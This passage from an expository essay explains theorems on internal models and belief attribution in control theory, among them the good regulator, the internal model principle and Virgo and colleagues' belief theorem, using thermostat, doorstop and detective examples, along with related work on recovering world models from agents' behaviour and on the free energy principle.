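The example meets all four. Its attracting set has six members, one for each clock state. In each member, the needle is at 0 and the counter shows the clock's remainder. While the needle is at 0, the counter advances by one whatever else happens.

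Baltieri and colleagues prove from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, both plant and controller, inside the attracting set. The map μ sends each state of the full system to the controller's part of it. It reaches every controller state that occurs in the attracting set, and it respects the dynamics because the controller runs without input there.

Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the environment alone also requires assuming that each environment state corresponds to exactly one full state. Each environment state then determines a full state, which includes a controller state. In the example, this map from environment to controller sends each clock state to its remainder.

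The proofs are short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. A reader of Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle*, which explains Wonham's version of the principle, remarked that the theorem seemed to assume its own conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but replied that the theorem is interesting because Wonham claims real controllers meet the assumptions when they are doing their job. The principle's value therefore depends on how often working controllers meet those assumptions.

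Wonham's own version has a stronger conclusion, that the controller contains a faithful copy of the environment, with a different controller state for each environment state. It also requires detectability, which means that different environment states lead to different sequences of controller states. The six-state clock does not meet this condition, because the counter runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 whether the clock starts at 0 or at 3. Wonham therefore merges the environment states that the controller cannot distinguish. This turns the clock into a three-state clock, and the counter is an exact copy of it. Baltieri and colleagues leave the clock as it is and let several of its states correspond to one state of the counter.

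### Doubts about running without input

The assumption that the controller runs without input comes from a common design where the controller responds only to error. On target there is no error, so nothing outside influences the controller. Thobani adds that a controller that needed fresh information at every moment would hardly have a model of its own. The controller can get the information it needs from the errors it receives before reaching the target, as it does from the needle's one movement in the example.

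Wonham also argues from robustness. If regulation must remain perfect under a sufficiently varied range of changes to the environment and the plant, then when the system is on target, the controller's next state cannot depend on the state of either, only on its own. This is the strongest argument for the assumption, but it applies only to perfect regulation.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the assumption strong and point out that many control strategies violate it. Their main example is a controller that must keep a noisy system within a margin around its target. The controller must keep reacting to the noise even while the system is within the margin.

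The thermostat whose heater sometimes fails to light is a case of this kind. It needs its sensor even though the system never leaves its target. It keeps the room at 1 or 2 by trying the heater again whenever the sensor gives L. A device that alternated between heating and cooling without using the sensor would do equally well until the heater first failed. It would then cool a room still at 1, and the temperature would fall to 0.

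Harwood raises a related objection in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*. In many real control systems, the error becomes small but never reaches zero. In the car example, it halves at every step, so the controller never stops receiving input. Harwood doubts that counting small errors as zero would work for every system, because in some, small differences grow.

### Doubts about one full state for each environment state

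Baltieri and colleagues find the assumption of one full state for each environment state hard to motivate in practice. The assumption fails after a small change to the example, in which a counter with six states, 0 to 5, replaces the three-state one and the other rules stay the same. The needle responds only to the remainder after division by 3, so it cannot distinguish a counter that agrees with the clock from one that is three places off. Errors and corrections work as before, and the needle still settles at 0 from every start.

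But when the clock is at 0, the counter may now be at 0 or 3, depending on how the system started. The attracting set has twelve states, two for each clock state, so the clock's state does not determine the counter's. The controller still models the whole system, but Hepburn and Wonham's argument no longer yields a model of the environment. The argument fails because the controller has more states than the task requires, although it regulates just as well.

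### From a model to a belief

A model in this sense is a map from the modelled system to the controller. A belief map goes the other way, from the controller's states to sets of states of the modelled system. Baltieri and colleagues connect the two by reversing μ. If M models X and both run without input, the belief attributed to M in state m is

ψ(m) = {x ∈ X : μ(x) = m}.

For the clock and the three-state counter, this gives ψ(0) = {0,3}, ψ(1) = {1,4} and ψ(2) = {2,5}. Someone who sees the counter at 0 and knows how it corresponds to the clock can conclude that the clock is at 0 or 3. One step later the counter is at 1 and the clock is at 1 or 4. Since μ reaches every state of M, none of these sets is empty, so ψ is an arrow of Rel⁺.

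To show that such beliefs change by Bayes' rule, Baltieri and colleagues construct a Bayesian filtering interpretation, the notion that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor introduced. They define its hidden process κ as follows:

- The observation is the present state x itself.
- The new hidden state can be any state that μ sends to the same place as the true next state.

For instance, the clock actually moves from 0 to 1, but κ allows the new state to be either 1 or 4 because μ sends both to 1. When the clock moves from 3 to 4, κ again allows 1 or 4.

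Suppose the counter is at 0, so the belief is {0,3}. The observation can then be 0 or 3, and in either case the new state can be 1 or 4. Bayes' rule therefore gives {1,4} for both observations, which is the belief attributed to the counter's next state.

The general proof uses the same idea. If x is in ψ(m), then μ sends the true next state of x to next(m), because M models X. The new states that κ allows are therefore exactly the members of ψ(next(m)). This holds for every x in ψ(m), so the new belief is the same whatever the observation, and the consistency equation holds exactly, with no need to forget anything.

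Applying this construction to the two theorems about controllers gives two sets of beliefs. Those about the full system require only the first three assumptions, while those about the environment alone require all four.

### Unused inputs and an approximate world

Baltieri and colleagues name two ways in which these interpretations are special. The first is that inputs do not affect the beliefs, which change only through prediction as the counter advances. This is because, by definition, a model of a system that runs without input must itself run without input. In Baltieri and Virgo's later construction of an ideal reasoner, by contrast, the next belief can depend on each observation.

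The other is that the beliefs are about an approximation of the modelled system. The real clock always goes from 0 to 1, while the clock described by κ may go from 0 to either 1 or 4. This approximation makes the observations useless. If κ followed the real clock, an observation of 0 would show that the next state was 1, and the belief {1,4} would be less precise than Bayes' rule requires. κ agrees with the real dynamics only if μ is one-to-one, in which case each belief contains a single state.

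The beliefs also never overlap, because μ sends each state of X to only one state of M. Beliefs in the theorem for embodied agents can overlap, as the thermostat's {0,1,2} and {0,1,2,3} do. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorist's notion of a model is a special case of a Bayesian filtering interpretation.

Because a model of this kind does not use its inputs, it can be merely correlated with what it models. Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. By the definition, each clock models the other, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other.

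Harwood also retells an example of Thobani's in which nothing resembles control. High and low waves alternate on a beach, one each hour. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays there for good. Its decaying radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. That and the rock's position together determine whether the present wave is high or low. The rock meets Wonham's conditions, so it counts as containing a model of the waves.

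### The two belief theorems compared

Virgo and colleagues describe the companion result as showing that anything that is a model also has a model. Their own theorem derives beliefs directly from regulation and needs fewer assumptions.

Baltieri and colleagues' set-up fits into the framework for embodied agents if the environment and plant together are treated as the agent's environment, the controller's state as the action, and the plant's state as the sensor value. With the attracting set as the regulating set, Theorem 3.4 gives each controller state a belief consisting of the pairs of environment and plant states that occur with it in the attracting set. The companion result's beliefs about the full system contain the same possibilities, but each possibility also includes the controller's own state.

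The theorem for embodied agents doesn't assume that the system runs without input or that each environment state corresponds to only one full state. For the six-state counter, it gives counter states 0 and 3 the same belief about the clock, {0,3}, even though the clock's state does not determine the counter's. Virgo and colleagues also keep the real dynamics and let the agent forget, whereas the companion result changes the world so that the vague belief becomes exactly right.

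They also point out that the companion result requires the controller to observe the plant fully, which limits its use for embodied agents. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a controller can receive the plant's whole state and ignore most of it. In the example, the three-state counter would still synchronize with the clock if it responded only to whether the needle was at 0, and advanced two places whenever the needle was elsewhere.

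Running without input is the more serious restriction, because it excludes agents that must keep sensing to stay on target, such as the thermostat with the unreliable heater. The possibilistic version of the theorem for embodied agents does cover that thermostat.

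## Trivial beliefs and the observer's choices

The theorem for embodied agents needs so few assumptions that it also covers objects nobody would call agents. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works just by being there. The theorem implies that an observer can interpret even a doorstop as having beliefs about its environment.

### A doorstop, a detective and a vehicle

A doorstop has one action, one sensor value and one state, written ∗. Suppose its environment consists of a door, which is open or closed, and the air, which is still or draughty. The doorstop keeps an open door open in still or draughty air. If the good states are those with an open door, the largest regulating set pairs ∗ with "open and still" and "open and draughty", and these two states make up the belief ψ(∗).

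This belief never changes, because the doorstop has no other state that could represent a different belief. It is consistent because a person who knew only that the door was open and the doorstop was in place would know the same a moment later. Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously, because the belief doesn't depend on the agent's state, however complicated the environment and the sets R and G are.

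At the other extreme they put a detective, who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. For a small version, suppose that one of three suspects, A, B and C, is guilty. The detective first checks A's alibi. If it is false, the detective accuses A. Otherwise the detective checks B's alibi and accuses B if it is false and C if it is true. A pair of detective and culprit is good unless the detective is accusing an innocent person. The largest regulating set gives these beliefs:

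| Detective's state | Belief about the culprit |
|---|---|
| Start | {A, B, C} |
| A cleared | {B, C} |
| Accusing A | {A} |
| Accusing B | {B} |
| Accusing C | {C} |

The beliefs narrow as evidence comes in, and they match what we would ordinarily say the detective knows. A detective who never left the office would also never accuse an innocent person, but their belief would always be {A, B, C}, just as a doorstop's would.

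Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's simulated agents between these extremes. Suppose a vehicle turns towards a lamp to keep it in view. The lamp can be far left, near left, ahead, near right or far right. The vehicle's state stores only the latest reading: *left*, *ahead* or *right*. In state *left* it turns one step left, which moves the lamp one position to the right in its field of view. In state *right* it does the opposite, and in state *ahead* it drives straight on.

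The pairs in which the vehicle's state matches the lamp's side form a regulating set. Under this set, the vehicle in state *left* believes that the lamp is far left or near left. If it turns and reads *left* again, a careful reasoner would know that the lamp had moved from far left to near left. The vehicle does not retain this information and returns to its earlier belief. Its beliefs follow the lamp from side to side, but it never combines two readings as the detective does.

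Virgo and colleagues attribute the range to how closely an agent is "intertwined" with its environment. The detective's success depends on feedback that runs through the detective's memory and the outside world, while the doorstop needs no feedback. They give no measure of intertwining and think there is much more to say about it.

### Modelling as advice to designers

Conant and Ashby complained that engineers had treated modelling as optional. They took their theorem to mean that anyone who wants a good regulator must first model the system. Virgo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from their own theorem, because someone making a doorstop doesn't need to model draughts, and the belief that an observer can attribute to the finished doorstop would not have helped them make it.

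The construction starts with behavior, because the belief map comes from a regulating set, and an observer can find a regulating set only for an agent that already has a definite way of behaving. Some designers begin with beliefs instead, as in games where a player sees only part of the state. This method works well when the right action depends on evidence gathered over many steps, but the theorem is not a reason to use it for every regulator.

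### Bookkeeping

A sceptic could object that the theorem only renames the objects it starts with. A subset of X × Y contains the same information as a map from X to subsets of Y, so a "belief" is just a row of R. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the belief map and the normative map as R and G "in disguise".

The thermostat example shows how much of the theorem is renaming. Two agent states and five temperatures give ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of pairs. A belief map assigns one of the 32 sets of temperatures to each agent state, so there are also 32 × 32 = 1,024 belief maps. Each set of pairs translates automatically into a belief map, and vice versa. But only 56 of the belief maps are consistent when the model is the actual room, and one of these makes both beliefs absurd. Of the other 55, fifteen satisfy the goal of keeping the room between 0 and 3,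 and only one satisfies the goal of keeping it at 1 or 2.

By the theorem, a map passes a test of reasoning exactly when the corresponding set passes a test of dynamics. This agreement depends on the definition of belief, so the theorem is more than a change of notation. If the agent is not allowed to forget, most of the 56 maps fail the test of reasoning, although the corresponding sets are still forward-closed. If beliefs are probabilities that follow Bayes' rule, some successful agents have no consistent beliefs about their actual environment.

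The objection is still right that anyone who knows R can write down ψ without learning anything new about the agent or its environment. The theorem justifies a way of describing a successful agent, so its value depends on whether the definition of belief is good.

### Beliefs that make a difference

If even a doorstop has beliefs, the word "belief" may seem meaningless. One way to address this is to determine when an agent's beliefs have to vary.

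Suppose that every agent state with a non-empty belief has the same belief B. A subjective good regulator's beliefs always lie within its goals, so B lies within the goal φ(x) for every such state x. B can therefore contain only environment states that all these goals share. If they share none, B would be empty, contradicting the assumption, so the beliefs must vary between these states.

The detective meets this condition, because accusing B is acceptable only if B is guilty and accusing C only if C is. The agent that has to find out which of two environments it is in also meets it. However, the condition concerns only states with non-empty beliefs. An observer who chose a regulating set with the single pair (accusing B, B) would attribute just one belief to the detective. Adding the pair (accusing C, C) is enough to make the beliefs vary, and including the start of the investigation with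 all three possible culprits gives every belief in the table.

Beliefs can also vary when the goals are the same in every state. The thermostat that keeps the room between 0 and 3 has the same goal in h and c, but its two beliefs differ in all fifteen regulating sets. A more general test uses the largest regulating set, which pairs each agent state with exactly those environment states from which the agent would succeed forever. If two agent states have different beliefs under this set, then in some environment state the agent would succeed from one and fail from the other. At temperature 3, for instance, the thermostat succeeds if it starts in c and fails if it starts in h.

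If the thermostat's heater blows cold air, the largest regulating set contains all eight good pairs, so both beliefs are {0,1,2,3}. The thermostat then does no better than a doorstop, although nothing inside it has changed. Beliefs that vary with an agent's state therefore distinguish agents whose state matters to their success from those whose state does not.

As of December 2026, no published critique of the 2025 theorem appears to exist. The closest is by Thobani, who criticizes the definitions of "model" in the 1970 theorem and the internal model principle. Thobani argues that when a definition covers far too much, one can reject the definition, give up the concept, or accept that the concept applies more widely than anyone thought. Thobani would reject the definition, while Virgo and colleagues accept the wider concept and allow that many of its instances are trivial.

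Thobani's main example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumps that get smaller until the ground is level. The spring's length follows the height of the ground closely enough to meet the internal model principle's criteria for a model. Thobani denies that the spring is a model, because it doesn't use this correspondence and can't be run on its own to predict the ground ahead. All its information comes from the ground at that moment.

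Using the largest regulating set leads to a similar conclusion. In Thobani's example, regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level, whatever the length of the spring. If the spring can start at any length, the largest regulating set pairs every length with every height of level ground, so the spring has only one belief, that the ground is level. An observer can attribute exact beliefs about the height by choosing a smaller set, but those beliefs make no difference to whether regulation succeeds.

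Thobani's own standard is stricter and requires a genuine model to make predictions that an agent or controller can use to guide its actions. The thermostat's state matters to its success, but the thermostat makes no predictions, so by this standard it has no model. Thobani also warns that enactivists who find models in a controller's dynamics without requiring representation need some other way to keep the notion of a model from becoming trivial. The warning applies to Virgo and colleagues, who hope that their kind of model will suit enactivism.

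*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers Conant and Ashby's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings. But it is more tolerant of weak senses of "model", and treats even those much weaker than a probabilistic causal model as worth including in a definition. A weak sense does little harm if people state it and don't draw conclusions that need a strong one. The theorem supports the claim that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs, but not the claim that brains must simulate the world.

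### One machine, many readings

The thermostat has fifteen belief maps for a single goal in a single room, and more if the observer replaces the room with a simpler model. Virgo and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. The beliefs may then seem to belong to the observer rather than the thermostat.

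They reply with Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Philosophers disagree about what the strategy's success shows about the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical tool that implies nothing about what the system is. But Dennett wrote in 1981 that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if talk of agency is useful in explaining a system, this is good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this inference because we can predict what animals will do by attributing intentions to them without establishing that they have any.

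Virgo and colleagues take a middle position. Taking the stance is optional, but the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real, as Dennett argued in 1991. An observer can therefore choose only among the interpretations that the dynamics allow. For example, none of the 1,024 possible belief maps about the actual room makes the thermostat with reversed wiring a subjective good regulator for temperatures 1 and 2.

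This is a good reply to the objection that the beliefs are arbitrary, but it does not make the thermostat a believer by Dennett's standard, which is whether attributing beliefs to a system predicts its behaviour well. To find a regulating set, an observer must already know how the agent and environment behave, and the observer could predict the agent from that knowledge alone.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, Simon McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo examine how many interpretations a system can have. They ignore the system's internal states and consider only its policy, meaning how its actions depend, possibly with some randomness, on what it has sensed and done so far. They then imagine a "teleo-environment" for the system, which returns sensor values and also produces a hidden signal of success or no success at each step. If the policy maximises the probability of at least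 one success, an observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

Every system has at least one such reading, because every policy is optimal if success is impossible whatever the system does. Other readings are more specific, and some combination of belief and goal can make a policy the only optimal one exactly when that policy is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible, so no other policy is optimal. A genuinely random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

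So no behaviour is unique to agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle, by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. With this construction, an observer could attribute to the thermostat the belief that it must heat after every L and cool after every H or fail forever. McGregor, timorl and Virgo doubt that explaining a real system in this way will often be useful.

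Their framework also shows that an attributed belief can depend on the attributed goal. Suppose an agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment 1. Otherwise it enters environment 2, and it can't tell which one it is in. On the second step, action a brings success in environment 1, and action b brings success in environment 2. Although Bayes' rule gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9, b is the better action, because the goal is to succeed at least once and an agent in environment 1 has already done so. The total chance of success is 1 with b and 0.9 with a.

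The best agent therefore acts as if it were certain of being in environment 2. McGregor, timorl and Virgo call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. Under this rule, the observer updates the attributed belief on the evidence and on the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They prove that if a reading is permissible at one step, the updated reading is permissible at the next. The result can fail for agents with limited memory.

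They name two gaps in their theory. First, it gives no way to judge one permissible reading better or more natural than another, although Dennett thought the stance much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in limits on an agent's memory and computing power. Second, the theory cannot distinguish beliefs that pick out the same facts. For example, somebody may believe a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Virgo and colleagues' belief maps have the same limitation, because a set of environment states is the same set however one describes it.

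### Recovering a model from behaviour

Other theorems recover a model from what the agent does, which leaves the observer much less choice, but the agent must meet much stronger conditions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden binary variable determines which one works.

Suppose treatment A cures the patient with probability p if the variable is 1 and never otherwise, and treatment B cures with probability q if it is 0 and never otherwise. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent the value of α. The two treatments are equally good when αp = (1 − α)q. If an optimal agent switches from B to A at α = 0.6, the experimenter can infer that 0.6p = 0.4q, so q is 1.5 times p.

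*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies this idea to a whole environment. The agent must do well under a large family of interventions. Each intervention either changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables or hides some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention is in force. If it always responds optimally, one can work out from its policies which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects its utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the possible error in these probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

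The proof requires that the utility function is known and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables on which its utility depends. It also covers only "almost all" environments. One finely tuned exception is an environment with a variable that changes the spread of the outcome but never its average, so that changing the variable would never change the best decision.

A thermostat would fail the test because it works only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. Levine points out that if someone connects its output to an air conditioner, it will cool the room it was built to warm.

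Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent sees the environment's full state, and its actions can change that state. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer then offers it either-or goals, and its first action shows which alternative has the better prospects. From enough of these choices the observer can estimate the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

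√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only half the best possible chance of success, if it can handle goals with up to 101 subgoals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that it has to meet on the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

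They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state.

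The table sets these theorems beside the one for embodied agents.

| | Virgo and colleagues | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success required | One goal, forever | One utility function, under many interventions | Many goals in one environment |
| What the agent observes | Sensor values | Some variables, and which intervention is in force | The full state |
| What the observer starts from | The agent, the environment and the good set | The agent's policies and its utility function | The agent's policy and its goals |
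| What the observer obtains | A permitted reading of each agent state as a belief | The causal structure and its probabilities | The transition probabilities |

The results concern different parts of what an agent might know. Richens and colleagues recover how the environment changes, which corresponds to the function f in an attributed model, for an agent that always knows the present state. Virgo and colleagues take f from the environment and obtain beliefs about the present state. An observer can't tell from a thermostat's rule which of a thousand rooms it is in, because the same simple rule works in all of them. An agent that can carry out thousands of different instructions in one environment has to respond to many more of that environment's details.

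Even so, recovering a model depends on knowing the goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal, a problem McGregor, timorl and Virgo study. Richens and colleagues also do not claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan, or say what it knows in a deeper sense. Thobani requires a model to guide behaviour, which their theorem does not show either.

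They dismiss Conant and Ashby's result because they do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. They make a related complaint about theorems that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices, since even purely random behaviour can be fitted this way. Virgo and colleagues' theorem is less exposed to this complaint because it requires the agent to succeed in the environment that the beliefs are about, but the doorstop example shows that success can be very easy. These critics see their own work as possible groundwork for methods that extract models from agents trained on many tasks.

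### The free energy principle

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge a resemblance between their theorem and some versions of the free energy principle, which treats perception and action as ways of reducing a single quantity. For a belief q about a hidden state and an observation x, this quantity, the variational free energy, is

F(q, x) = D(q ‖ p(·|x)) − log p(x).

Here p(·|x) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from it. D is never negative and is 0 only if q equals p(·|x). The other term, −log p(x), is the surprise of the observation x, which is larger when x is less probable.

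With the 80% sensor from the Bayes' rule example, the reading L has probability 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. An agent that gives "cold" the correct probability of 0.8 after this reading has a free energy of 1 bit, and one that ignores the reading and stays at 0.5 has about 1.32 bits. Levine explains that minimising free energy over a simple family of beliefs approximates Bayes' rule with a practical amount of computation. In active inference, the version that covers action, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. For example, an agent that strongly expects a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

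The principle resembles this result in how beliefs arise. Some versions of the principle use a "synchronisation map", which relates a system's internal states to the states outside it, somewhat as ψ does. The map comes from a stationary state, in which the overall probabilities no longer change, much as ψ comes from a forward-closed set. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to understand this argument without its approximations and technical assumptions. They do not know whether their result relates to the principle in any precise way.

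According to McGregor, timorl and Virgo, researchers working on the free energy principle tend to look for a single privileged belief for each state of a system, while Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose among many.

### Reducing the observer's role

An observer who applies the theorem chooses the agent's boundary, its goal, and a regulating set. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce how much depends on these choices.

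One is to study all the possible choices together, which they think category theory would suit well. This is easy to do by hand when the boundary between thermostat and room is fixed. There are 1,024 possible good sets. Every non-empty forward-closed set contains the pairs (h,1) and (c,2), because the system ends up alternating between them wherever it starts. The thermostat is therefore a good regulator for exactly the 256 good sets that contain both pairs, whatever the observer prefers. Doing the same for every possible boundary would be much harder.

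Another suggestion is to rank the choices by a numerical score, but the ranking depends heavily on the score used. For the thermostat, a score for precision would favour the smallest regulating set, while a score for the number of starting pairs from which the beliefs are true would favour the largest.

Ruffini scores regulators by how much they simplify the world's output. This score cannot be computed exactly, but an ordinary file-compression program can estimate it. A doorstop in a draughty house could score well, since it turns an irregular record of a door opening and closing into a constant one. The score measures the regulator's effect, so measuring how much its beliefs vary would require a separate score. Ruffini also shows that a successful regulator behaves as if it were minimising the complexity of the output, but stresses that this does not describe its mechanism.

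A third possibility is to take the goal from biology. Enactivists and theorists of autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself, give an organism's maintenance of its own metabolism priority over other goals one might attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could then be all the states in which the system still exists. If the observer also always takes the largest regulating set, the observer has only the boundary left to choose.

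Grounding goals in survival changes nothing for the shellfish on the tidal shore, because its good set already consists of the states in which it is alive, and it still needs exact beliefs about the tide to survive. The thermostat, however, exists at every temperature in the example, so its good set would contain all ten pairs. In both of its states it would believe only that the room has some temperature between 0 and 4, which is as trivial as what the doorstop believes.
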